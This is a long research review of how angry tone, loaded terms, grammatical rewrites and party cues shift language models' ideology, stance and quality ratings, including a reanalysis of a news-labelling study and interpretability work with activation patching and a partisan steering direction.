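No published experiment seems to have compared the ideology scores a model gives to the same political claim in calm wording and in exasperated or angry wording. None seems to have varied the speaker's role, the tone and the topic framing together either, so nobody knows whether an angry tone matters more when, for example, the speaker is a union organiser. The existing evidence comes from work on stance, an analysis of real news articles, and models that judge the quality of answers.

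### Two predictions about anger

An angry tone could make ideology scores more extreme, or it could move them all towards whichever side of politics the rater associates with anger. In an invented example, the calm versions of a left-wing and a right-wing claim score 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), and anger moves each score by 6 points. The angry versions would score 24 and 76 if anger made the scores more extreme, or 36 and 76 if the rater associated anger with the right.

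| How the rater treats anger | Left claim (calm score 30) | Right claim (calm score 70) |
|---|---|---|
| As a sign of strong views | 24 | 76 |
| As typical of the right | 36 | 76 |
| As typical of the left | 24 | 64 |

Testing only right-wing claims couldn't separate the first explanation from the second, and testing only left-wing claims couldn't separate the first from the third.

The target of the anger can also affect the score. "I am sick of hearing that a small rise in the minimum wage will ruin this country" expresses anger at people who oppose the rise, while a matching right-wing sentence would express anger at people who support it. If a rater treats anger at the right as left-wing and anger at the left as right-wing, both sentences will get more extreme scores, even though the rater doesn't associate anger itself with either side. Researchers could check for this by including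 versions in which the anger has no political target, such as irritation at having to repeat a point.

The second prediction also depends on which political side a model associates with anger. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) analysed posts on a social network of language-model agents and found that conservative posts expressed more anger, disgust and fear, while liberal posts expressed more optimism and joy. A model that applied the same association when rating texts would place angry texts further right.

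*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a similar effect after altering the internal activity of open-weight models to strengthen particular emotions. Negative emotions moved the models' answers on policy questions to the right and positive ones moved them to the left, but the models' rankings of political parties changed little. The study measured the models' own answers, however, not the ratings they gave to text.

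Models differ in which party they associate with anger. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compared the words that people and models associate with each US party. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness were more closely linked to Democrats in Llama 3, but to Republicans in Mistral and in people. For Claude Haiku, only fear differed significantly between the parties. If a model associates anger with criticism of Democrats, it might score an angry text with no clear target as right-wing, while a model with the opposite association might score it as left-wing.

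### When negative wording looks like opposition

Anger could also lead a model to misread which side of an issue a text is on. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that models tend to mistake positive wording for support and negative wording for opposition. A model that made this mistake would place an angry defence of the minimum wage too far to the right. Neither of the two predictions covers this error, because it depends on whether the text supports or opposes something, not on whether it comes from the left or the right.

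*Beyond Ideological Similarity* (Chatterjee and Bauer, 2026) gives an example of such an error. In one tweet, a user complains that people can't understand feminism even when somebody explains it calmly. RoBERTa, a small, older language model, classified the tweet as opposing feminism.

Negative tone doesn't explain all of RoBERTa's errors. The model classified another tweet as favourable to feminism, perhaps because it mentions laws on paid maternity leave, although the tweet also asks "WHEN WILL THIS MADNESS STOP" and carries a hashtag that calls feminism cruelty. Chatterjee and Bauer tried four kinds of further training on political news, and all four fixed both errors, including the two that didn't teach the model anything about tone.

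They also tested whether learning to predict the tone of news articles helps a model label tweets as left, centre or right. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The score rose from 50.1 to 51.1 on political issues that the model had seen in training and fell from 28.1 to 27.9 on new ones, but neither change was statistically significant. These results fit their warning that tone is not a stable proxy for left-right ideology, but they don't show that a model ignores tone when it assigns a label.

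Larger models can distinguish sentiment from stance when the prompt explains the difference. *Enhancing LLM-Based Text Classification in Political Science* (2024) used definitions and 80 labelled examples to separate the two in texts about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. One example, "This investigation is unfair, but Kavanaugh will be confirmed", has negative sentiment but supports the nominee.

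### Sentiment and ideology labels in 9,830 news articles

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) examines whether an article's sentiment towards a topic, such as Donald Trump or healthcare, affects whether raters label the article left, centre or right, and whether the effect is stronger for models than for people.

The analysis used 9,830 articles from AllSides, a company that rates the political slant of US news, and had three steps:

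1. **Ideology labels.** AllSides' experts had already labelled every article. Three models then labelled the same articles: GPT-4o-mini, a copy of GPT-4o-mini that Chatterjee had fine-tuned (trained further) on 2,000 articles with expert labels, and Llama 3.3 70B.
2. **Sentiment scores.** In separate sessions, Llama 3.3 70B listed the people and concepts in each article and scored the sentiment towards each of them from -1 to +1. An older Llama model matched them to AllSides' topic tags, and Chatterjee combined the scores for each topic.
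3. **Estimated effects.** Chatterjee estimated how strongly each rater's labels depended on the sentiment scores. The scores were the same for every rater, so any difference between raters had to come from their ideology labels.

A simple correlation between sentiment and ideology labels could be misleading, because an article's topics may affect both. Articles about immigration, for instance, might be more negative about Trump than other articles and also more likely to get a left-wing label. Chatterjee used double machine learning to remove the influence of the topics. One machine-learning model predicts each article's ideology label from its topics, and a second predicts its sentiment from its topics. Subtracting these predictions from the actual values leaves the parts that the topics can't explain, here called Y for the label and F for the sentiment. The effect is the slope that relates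 the two:

effect = Σ(F × Y) / Σ(F²)

The prediction for each article comes from models trained on other articles, so they can't simply memorise its label.

As an invented example, code left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, and take two articles about Trump. The predicted labels are 1.8 and 1.1 and the actual labels are 2 and 1, which leaves +0.2 and -0.1. Sentiment towards Trump is 0.5 above its prediction in the first article and 0.5 below in the second. The effect is

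(0.5 × 0.2 + (-0.5) × (-0.1)) / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.3

An extra point of sentiment towards Trump goes with a label 0.3 categories further right. Chatterjee estimated the effects of 20 topics together, so this figure holds sentiment towards the other 19 constant.

Sentiment towards six topics had a statistically significant effect on the labels from all four raters. The table shows how many categories the average label moved when sentiment towards each topic rose by one standard deviation. Positive numbers are shifts to the right.

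| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | -0.029 | -0.032 | -0.031 | -0.042 |
| Barack Obama | -0.038 | -0.049 | -0.038 | -0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | -0.044 | -0.060 | -0.048 | -0.063 |
| Democratic Party | -0.046 | -0.054 | -0.047 | -0.051 |

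These effects are small. Llama's figure for Trump is equivalent to about 11 in every 100 articles moving one category to the right, compared with about 4 for the experts. The three most common topics (elections, politics and presidential elections) did not significantly affect any rater's scores.

Chatterjee concludes that the models without fine-tuning inflate the effects two- to threefold. The table supports this only for Trump, where GPT-4o-mini's effect was 2.0 times the experts' and Llama's was 2.5 times. For the other five topics, the models' effects were 1.1 to 1.5 times the experts', and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped with the experts'. Some of these smaller differences may be real, but the evidence for them isn't clear.

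Two further results, for the White House and for defence and security, were significant only for Llama. They are weak evidence that sentiment affects Llama differently from the other raters, because 20 topics and four raters gave 80 estimates, and about four of those would be significant by chance even if sentiment had no effect.

A second analysis covered only the 1,424 articles with the Trump tag. It compared articles at the 25th percentile of sentiment towards Trump with articles at the 75th, which were more favourable. The more favourable sentiment moved the average label to the right by

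- 0.316 categories for Llama 3.3 70B,
- 0.255 for GPT-4o-mini,
- 0.158 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, and
- 0.135 for the experts.

These shifts are larger than those in the table, probably because the table covers all 9,830 articles, most of which don't have the Trump tag. The experts' interval, from -0.001 to +0.270, just includes zero. This doesn't show that the experts ignored how an article treated Trump, because the analysis of all the articles used the same expert labels and found a clear effect, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.059.

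Chatterjee also checked whether sentiment towards Trump affected the labels through the article's sentiment towards politics in general. For every rater, this indirect path accounted for about a tenth of the effect or less.

### Why these effects are not effects of tone

An article that praises Trump's record usually takes a position further right than one that condemns it, so a rater should label the two differently. The effect of sentiment toward Trump on the experts' labels is therefore probably not an error, and neither is much of its effect on the models' labels.

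The signs in the table differ by topic, which supports this reading. More negative coverage of Trump went with labels further left, more negative coverage of Obama with labels further right, and more negative coverage of elections with no detectable change. Negative wording alone would have had the same effect on every topic. The raters seem to have responded to whom the article favoured rather than how negative it sounded.

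The analysis also couldn't detect a tone that makes scores more extreme, because it estimates only one slope for each topic.

The difference between the models and the experts is harder to dismiss. A model that treats praise of Trump as a stronger sign of right-wing views than experts do will make mistakes when a text's view of Trump doesn't match its ideology. For example, it might label a conservative columnist's attack on Trump's tariffs as left-wing. Chatterjee warns of errors like this in balanced articles and on topics that become less partisan after a model's training.

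But the experts' labels may also depend less on the text than the model's labels do. Chatterjee notes that human raters bring expectations about news outlets to the task. If an outlet's reputation decides some of the experts' labels, those labels will follow an article's sentiment less closely than the model's. The model would then appear to rely too much on sentiment when it had only relied more on the text.

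Chatterjee calls the effects causal, which is a strong claim given that nobody altered the articles. Journalists who favour Trump also choose different facts, quotations and arguments from those who don't, and any of these could affect the label. Double machine learning adjusts only for the variables the researcher includes. Chatterjee included topics, but not the article's outlet, author, date or length. An experiment would have to change only the sentiment of an article, which is very hard when the sentiment is towards a politician.

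A further problem is that Llama 3.3 70B both measured the sentiment and served as one of the raters. Suppose it misreads an ironic article as praise for Trump. It will give the article too high a sentiment score, and it may also label it too far to the right. The other raters don't share the mistake, so for them it is just noise in the sentiment score. If b is a rater's true sensitivity to sentiment, V is the variance of the true sentiment and E is the variance of Llama's errors, then the estimates are roughly

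other raters: b × V / (V + E)

Llama, if its errors affect its labels as much as true sentiment does: b

With invented values of b = 0.10, V = 3 and E = 1, the estimate is 0.075 for the other raters and 0.10 for Llama. Llama would look a third more sensitive than the other raters even if all of them were equally sensitive. Using separate sessions for the two tasks doesn't prevent this, because a model can make the same error on the same article in both sessions. Chatterjee did not have a person check the sentiment scores, so the size of Llama's errors is unknown.

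Shared errors don't explain GPT-4o-mini's results as easily, because it wasn't used to measure sentiment and its Trump effect was still twice as large as the experts'. Shared errors could explain this only if GPT-4o-mini and the model that measured sentiment tended to misread the same articles.

### Two conclusions about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning reduced GPT-4o-mini's Trump effect from 0.086 to 0.045, almost the same as the experts' 0.043. It also moved the effect closer to the experts' on four of the other five topics. On the fifth, the Republican Party, the effect went from above the experts' to equally far below it. The model's F1 score rose from 50 to 72.

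This is roughly what fine-tuning should do. Training rewarded the model for reproducing the experts' labels, so it learned to give sentiment about as much weight as they do. If AllSides' experts rated angry articles as more extreme than they are, a model trained on their labels would probably make the same mistake.

Llama's F1 score of 55 was slightly better than GPT-4o-mini's 50 before fine-tuning, but its Trump effect was larger. A comparison of only three models is just enough to show that a more accurate rater doesn't necessarily depend less on a given feature.

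An earlier version of the study reached the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. That version, which Chatterjee published at a conference workshop in July 2026, covered only 1,265 articles and combined related topics into nine groups. Sentiment had a significant effect on the fine-tuned model's scores in three groups and on the original GPT-4o-mini's scores in one, but no significant effect on the experts' or Llama's scores. Chatterjee took this as a sign that fine-tuning had taught the model to link sentiment with ideology, a shortcut that human experts don't use.

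The numbers don't support that interpretation well. For articles on foreign affairs and climate, the fine-tuned model's effect was -0.013 and significant, while the experts' was -0.014 but not significant because the estimate was less precise. The model and the experts did differ in direction on social issues, but that group contained only 22 articles. The larger study is better evidence because it has nearly eight times as many articles and found clear effects for the experts. However, it covers only one small model, and the result might not hold for other models or training data.

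### Emotional wording and model judges

Researchers have tested how emotional wording affects a language model's choice of the better of two answers to a question. These experiments concern the quality of answers rather than their ideology, but they change the tone while trying to keep the content the same. Nobody seems to have done this for ideology scores.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues rewrote answers to maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Six language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, kept between 65% and 80% of their verdicts after the change, compared with at least 97% when they saw the same prompt again unchanged. The judges tended to prefer the answer without emotion. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest.

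Emotional tone also strongly affects newer judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used the same kind of rewrites with judges including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, fearful or sad, these judges kept only 9% to 42% of their verdicts. GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning kept the fewest, 9%, when the answer was angry.

How often a judge changes its verdict can depend on which answer carries the emotion, so the two sets of figures don't show that judges have become worse. A judge that always rejected the emotional answer would change every verdict when the better answer was emotional and none when the worse one was, so it would keep 50% of its verdicts over an equal mix of the two. Subramanian's figures cover only negative emotions in the better answer, where such a judge would change every verdict.

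Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, applied each tone to the better answer and the worse answer in turn. They also subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they reran the judge on an identical prompt.

The study focused mainly on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Emotional tone affected these models more than any other feature tested, including the order of the answers, their length and fake citations. When the better answer was emotional, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, so tone changed verdicts even when the choice had been clear. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) also found that when an emotional rewrite changed a verdict, the judge moved away from the rewritten answer in 97% of cases.

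To test whether damaged content in the rewrites could explain the results, Subramanian had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 compare every rewrite with its original, and excluded any whose final answer or substance either model found changed. The results hardly changed. For sad rewrites, for instance, the share of verdicts that Opus kept went from 42% to 43%.

Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, even though the substance of the answers stayed the same. In these tests both answers reach the correct result, and one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. The judges had instructions to consider helpfulness, and a furious or frightened explanation of a sum may be less helpful to a student. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rater who scores the position stated in a text, because tone alone doesn't change the position.

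The direction of the effect doesn't carry over to ideology either. Emotional wording lowers an answer's quality score, but a left-right scale has no bad end. The lower quality scores therefore give no reason to expect an angry text to score further left, further right or further from the centre. Recent models can still respond strongly to emotional wording when the substance is the same, so it is risky to assume that their ideology scores are unaffected by it. Fear affected the 2024 judges most and cheerfulness least, so a test of ideology scores that used only angry rewrites could miss an effect of fear.

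## Experiments that reword a claim, and measurements inside models

Besides making a text sound angry or sad, researchers have changed the words used for a topic, the assumptions built into a question and the grammar of a sentence. Three such experiments are large enough to be informative, but none collected ideology scores. One measured whether models judged a claim to be true, and the other two measured the models' own opinions. They show how sensitive models are to wording, but not which way an ideology score would move.

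### Euphemisms and harsher terms

Jakob and colleagues gave their 930 pairs of German claims to six models and asked three times whether each claim was true or false. In one pair, "social contributions" became "mandatory contributions", a term the right uses for the same payments. Other replacements were openly insulting, such as "Dreckschleudern" ("dirt slingers") for coal-fired power stations.

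The five people who judged the political direction of each change also marked words as judgmental if they contained an opinion. Jakob and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how these properties changed the odds that a model would call the reworded claim true, controlling for the model's answer to the original.

Judgmental words lowered the odds that a model would call a claim true in all six models. Compared with a non-judgmental replacement, they multiplied those odds by a factor ranging from 0.13 (OpenAI's o4-mini) to 0.54 (Llama 4 Maverick). The factor was 0.40 for DeepSeek R1, which would lower a 60% chance of calling a claim true to about 37%.

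The political direction of the new word mattered much less. It had a significant effect in only three of the models, and the effect was inconsistent. o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Asking for an objective evaluation didn't remove the effect of judgmental words, but it did change Llama 3.3 70B from favouring left-leaning wording overall to favouring right-leaning wording on economic topics.

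Some of the "false" verdicts may be defensible. A model that rejects a claim containing "dirt slingers" may be responding to the insult, and with only two answers available it can't accept the fact and reject the word. Another possible explanation, from Jakob and colleagues, is that emotionally loaded language is rarer in reliable texts. A model that can't check a claim may therefore treat a harsh word as a sign of misinformation.

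Harsh wording can look like political bias in such an experiment. Suppose that judgmental words lower the share of "true" answers by 20 percentage points, and that 80% of the right-wing replacements are judgmental but only 20% of the left-wing ones. The share would then fall by an average of 16 points for the right-wing versions and 4 for the left-wing versions, even if political slant had no effect on the model's answers. For the same reason, a test of ideology scores needs both mild and harsh terms from each side.

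### Contested terms and built-in assumptions

*Framing the Narrative* uses a dataset called POLI-SHIFT to measure how wording changes a model's own stance. The dataset covers ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Some topics, such as Brexit and gun control, apply to only one country, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country. Ten models answered each question five times on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and five times in writing, using up to 50 words.

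In the test of contested terms, each question has two versions that describe the same proposed policy in the vocabulary of opposing sides. In one pair, the policy is British military aid, either to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation".

The test of built-in assumptions uses separately written items. One multiple-choice statement is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another is that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from Americans. The written questions are worded as if such a claim were true, and they call for an explanation of how it happens.

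The effect is the average stance under one side's wording minus the average under the other side's. Positive numbers mean a model's answers moved towards the side whose wording was used. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, written | Assumptions, multiple choice | Assumptions, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +1.55 | +0.92 | +0.46 | +1.69 |
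| GPT-6 Luna | +1.01 | +0.36 | +0.92 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | +0.51 | +0.27 | +1.26 | +1.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.71 | +1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.34 | +1.79 |

The effects were positive for all ten models in all four columns, and averaged 0.74 points for contested terms and 1.14 for assumptions. How easily a model is swayed can't be summarized in one number. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, hardly reacted to contested terms, but its written answers changed more with the assumptions than those of the other four models in the table. The effect of contested terms also varied widely by topic, from 1.10 points on Gaza to only 0.28 on immigration.

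Changing the terms also switched some answers from support to opposition or the reverse, in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. A neutral paraphrase might also have caused some of these reversals, but the experiment didn't include one. Arbitrary sensitivity to wording is less likely to explain the average effects, because it would move answers in both directions about equally.

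A lower agreement score doesn't always mean less support for the policy. A person who favours arming Ukraine might disagree with the "Kiev regime" version to avoid endorsing its description of the war. They can't use the five-point scale to accept the policy and reject the description.

The written answers avoid that restriction, but three language models scored the stance of each one, a task close to rating somebody else's text. The scoring models weren't shown which version of the question had produced an answer, but an answer could reveal it by repeating "unprovoked invasion". If the phrase changed their scores, part of the measured effect came from the scoring. Scoring wouldn't explain the effects in the multiple-choice format, where no model had to interpret the answer.

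The assumption results are harder to read as changes of opinion, because the paired statements make different claims. In the multiple-choice format, the researchers reversed the scores for one side's statements, so that stronger agreement with them gave a lower score. A model that rated both immigration statements 4 out of 5 would therefore receive a 4 and a 2. That counts as a 2-point effect, even though the model may treat both claims as true.

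The open-weight models gave one side's statements an average score of 4.29 and the other side's 2.47. Reverse-scoring the second average gives 6 − 2.47 = 3.53, so the effect is 4.29 − 3.53 = 0.76. On about a fifth of the topic-country combinations, the models on average agreed with both sets of statements, and these cases accounted for 38% of the total effect. The rest of the effect doesn't necessarily reflect a change in position either, since a model can accept one claim more firmly than it rejects another.

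### When a new term changes the claim

Whether two versions make the same claim depends on what the rater is scoring. "Atomkraft" and "Kernenergie" are both ordinary German words for nuclear power. The people who rated the word pairs for Jakob and colleagues saw no political shift between them and no judgement in either. A sentence calling for more nuclear power should get the same truth label, stance and ideology score with either word.

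The two versions of the Ukraine statement have less in common. They propose the same policy, so they should get the same score for support of military aid. But "unprovoked invasion" blames Russia for the war, while "special military operation" is the Russian government's term for it. A rater scoring sympathy for Ukraine would therefore be right to score the second version lower. *Framing the Narrative* acknowledges this problem and treats what the contested terms imply as part of the signal being tested.

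A pair of wordings can pass a strict factual check and still be unsuitable for testing ideology scores. Jakob and colleagues instructed their annotators that adding a judgmental modifier doesn't change the fact, so "government" and "puppet government" count as equivalent. That may be reasonable for checking a claim about government spending on roads, but not for scoring ideology, because "puppet" accuses the government of serving somebody else.

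A researcher who wants to keep such a pair can ask the model only how far the text supports military aid. Any difference between the scores for the two Ukraine versions is then an error. A researcher who instead asks where the text stands from left to right needs human readers to show how much difference is reasonable. If people place the two versions 15 points apart and a model places them 25 apart, only the extra 10 points suggest that the term affects the model's score too much.

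### Six grammatical rewrites

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) changed the grammar of 239 policy statements while keeping the politically loaded words the same. The statements came from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. The table shows how each rewrite changed a statement that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the door.

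| Rewrite | Wording of the example | Meaning | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "should not be able to request" | Reversed | 239 |
| Opposite | "should be unable to request" | Reversed | 239 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | "should be able to be requested by" | Kept | 194 |
| It-cleft | "It is the vaccination certificate that…" | Kept | 236 |
| Wh-cleft | "What the organizers … should be able to request is…" | Kept | 238 |
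| Support verb | "make a request for" | Kept | 122 |

A language model wrote the four kinds of rewrite meant to keep the meaning, and the researchers checked them by hand. Four open-weight models then rated their agreement with each version 30 times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers instructed each model to answer as a voter, so the ratings again reflect the model's own stance.

The next table gives the typical difference between a model's average answers to the original and to the rewrite. It is the root mean square, calculated from the variances that Huang and colleagues report, so it shows the size of the changes but not their direction.

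| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It-cleft | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Wh-cleft | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Active/passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Support verb | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Averages of 30 answers would differ by only about 0.1 from random variation between runs, so the rewrites did change the models' answers. The change was smaller in the larger model of each family.

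Some of the change may be legitimate, because an it-cleft can add to a sentence's meaning. "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests that they shouldn't be able to request anything else. Someone who would also let them request a test result could agree with the original and hesitate over the rewrite. The support-verb version adds no such implication, and it changed the answers least. The results don't compare these rewrites with ordinary paraphrases, so grammatical constructions may not matter more than any other small edit.

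Negations and opposites caused the most errors. A model that agrees with a statement should disagree with its negation, but the two smaller models sometimes failed to reverse their answers in more than a fifth of the pairs counted. The smaller Qwen model failed in 48% of the pairs that combined a negation with a wh-cleft (a "what ... is ..." sentence). A rater with the same weakness would put some texts on the wrong side of an ideology scale.

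These error rates probably understate how often the larger models fail. Huang and colleagues counted only pairs in which the model clearly agreed or disagreed with both versions. The larger models gave more answers near the middle, and a change from clear support to neutrality doesn't count as a failure.

### How activation patching works

To find where in a model these changes arise, Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations, which each layer of the model updates in turn. In this experiment every prompt ended with "Score:", and the model computed its answer from the activations at that final position.

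The procedure for one statement and its rewrite has five steps:

1. Run the model on the original statement. Save the activations at the final position in every layer, along with the probability of each answer from 1 to 7.
2. Run the model on the rewrite and save its answer probabilities.
3. Run the rewrite again, but at one layer replace the activations at the final position with those saved from the original.
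4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and check whether the answer has moved back towards the original one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer.

The researchers measured the distance between two sets of answer probabilities by how much probability has to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one set into the other. They then calculated

restoration = 1 − (distance from the original after patching / distance from the original before patching)

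Suppose a model always answers 6 to the original and 3 to the rewrite, a distance of 3. After patching, half the probability is on 6 and half is on 5, which leaves a distance of 0.5. The restoration score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A score of 1 means patching completely restored the original answer, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it moved the answer further from the original answer.

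Patching the whole output of a layer worked best in the middle-to-late layers. Huang and colleagues also separately patched each layer's attention, which brings in information from other positions, and its feed-forward network, which processes each position by itself. Patching either one restored much less, and in the larger models it mostly moved answers towards neutral rather than back to the original.

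Much of this pattern follows from the design. In the earliest layers, the model has carried almost no information about the statement to the activations for "Score:", so swapping them can't restore much. In the last layer, the activations at the final position completely determine the answer, so swapping them must restore it. The informative result is the layer where the restoration score begins to rise, which shows when the information behind the answer has reached the final position, but not where the model first treated the two wordings differently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they found where a swap is enough to restore the answer, not where the change originated.

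The procedure also can't show whether a change in the model's answer is a mistake or a correct reading. For negations and opposites, the researchers patched only pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its answer. They patched no other kinds of rewrite in the two larger models, so the results for those models show how a justified change reaches the answer. In the smaller models, rewrites that should have kept the meaning gave a similar pattern, so justified and unjustified changes seem to reach the answer by much the same route.

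Other methods point to different layers. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama 3 8B that added a direction associated with disagreement to the activations while the model wrote. The effect was largest at layer 8 and negligible at layer 24. This needn't contradict the patching result, because an early change can influence many later calculations, while swapping activations works best once the original information has reached the layer being swapped. Claims that a model "processes politics" in certain layers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how those layers were identified.

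### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for information about political parties in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam ran the model on 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, and saved the activations at the last position in each of the model's 32 layers. Tam then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the author's party from these activations.

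The probe gives each of the 4,096 activations in a layer a weight. The weights define a direction, ω, and a tweet's partisan score is the sum of its activations h multiplied by those weights:

partisan score = h · ω

Positive scores mean Republican and negative scores mean Democratic. In the first few layers, the probe did little better than guessing. From about layer 14, it separated the parties well. At layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time.

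When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for only 64.4% of tweets. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 94%, which measures how well the scores rank pairs of tweets. But the two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart, so if each party's scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages would classify about 83% of tweets correctly. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about party that the model didn't use, or didn't use well, when it answered.

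Tam then changed the activations at layer 18 while the model was writing. Removing the direction (ablation) sets the partisan score to zero, and adding a multiple of it (steering) pushes the score towards one party. With ω scaled to length 1, the changes are

ablation: h − (h · ω)ω

steering: h + aω

where a is positive for a push towards the Republicans and negative for a push towards the Democrats. A case with two activations instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. If h is (5, 0) and ω is (0.6, 0.8), the partisan score is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Ablation gives (3.2, -2.4), which has a score of 0. Steering with a = 1 gives (5.6, 0.8), which has a score of 4.

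Tam tried this on 150 unfinished sentences, with pushes of 15% to 30% of the length of h. For a sentence about a $15 minimum wage, the push to the left produced text describing an Economic Policy Institute study that found gains for about 41 million workers. The push to the right produced text describing a study by the libertarian Cato Institute that found a cost of $1,200 a year per family. Other completions contained invented quotations attributed to real politicians from the matching side.

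The results were less consistent on other prompts. The leftward and rightward pushes both produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. For a sentence about adding judges to the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced a warning against the idea and the rightward push produced a defence of it, the reverse of the parties' usual positions. Removing the direction through ablation didn't reliably produce neutral text either, as the model then called Medicare for All a step back for patient care.

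The same direction may combine several properties of a text. Tam used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret, and ranked the features by how much they helped predict party. Five of the top ten responded almost entirely to one party's talking points. Another responded to high-conflict rhetoric, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were split 16 to 14 between the two parties. A score built from such features could respond to a combative style as well as to a position.

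A direction that separates Republicans from Democrats also isn't a left-right scale, because a probe can separate the two parties well without distinguishing a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one. Correlations across both parties have the same limitation. Tam notes that other definitions of political leaning might correspond to a different direction.

### Whether rating a text uses the same signals

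In these steering experiments, the model was writing its own text. To score someone else's text, it has to produce a number, which it may calculate from other information. The 64.4% result, the closest thing to a rating in Tam's study, shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a clear signal in its activations when it answers.

In a later study, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found a similar gap for generated text. Tam gave the same model 84 unfinished sentences, including one about cooking a steak. The sentences had an average partisan score of 0.169, while Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets -0.086. The sentences therefore scored as more Republican than the average Republican tweet, but the model completed them with balanced text. Tam concludes that training the model to be helpful and safe left the partisan direction in place but disconnected it from what the model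 normally writes.

The high scores also suggest that the scale doesn't carry over from tweets to other kinds of text. An unfinished sentence and a tweet may differ along the direction for reasons unrelated to party. Anyone using the partisan score in place of an ideology score would need to check it against human ratings of the same kind of text.

Tam interprets the direction partly as the model's representation of its user, and argues that the model adapts its answers to the politics it infers. But the tweets came from politicians, not users, and the probe could have picked up the position stated in a tweet, its author's party or the vocabulary that goes with either. These differences matter for an ideology score because a model might represent "this text opposes immigration" and "a Republican wrote this" separately, and a party label might affect only the second.

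In a direct test, a researcher could have an open-weight model rate the political position of the same claims with and without a party label, measure the cue effect, and then repeat the ratings with the partisan direction removed. If the scores for labelled and unlabelled versions moved closer together while left-wing and right-wing claims stayed as far apart as before, the label would be affecting the scores through that direction. If all the scores moved towards the centre, the model would be using the same direction to read the claims, and removing it would damage the measurement.

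Activation patching could narrow this down further by copying activations from the unlabelled run into the labelled one at the positions of the claim's own words. If this restored the original score, the label had changed how the model processed those words. If only a swap at the final position restored it, the label may have had its effect later, when the model combined the claim with what it associates with the party. The experiment would still need a control label with no political meaning, because adding any label changes the activations.

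No published study seems to have done this for ideology scores. The studies here also cover only open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't inspect or change the activations of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. They can only compare the scores those models give.

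## Effects on research and audits, and ways to reduce them

An error of a few points in one post's score rarely matters. But researchers usually average thousands of scores and compare groups, and averaging doesn't remove a cue's effect if the cue is more common in one group than in the other.

In a hypothetical case, groups A and B post the same claims about the minimum wage, so their correct average scores are equal. Exasperated wording lowers a model's score by 5 points on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), and group A uses such wording more often.

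| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct average score | 50 | 50 |
| Share of posts that are exasperated | 60% | 20% |
| Average error | 0.6 × (-5) = -3 | 0.2 × (-5) = -1 |
| Average score from the model | 47 | 49 |

Group A appears to be 2 points to the left of group B, although their claims are identical. This is differential measurement error, which means rating error whose average differs between the groups in a comparison. If the cue moves every score by the same amount,

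false difference = cue effect × (share of A's posts with the cue − share of B's posts with the cue)

If 40% of the posts in each group sounded exasperated, both averages would be 48, which is wrong, but the comparison between the groups would still be accurate.

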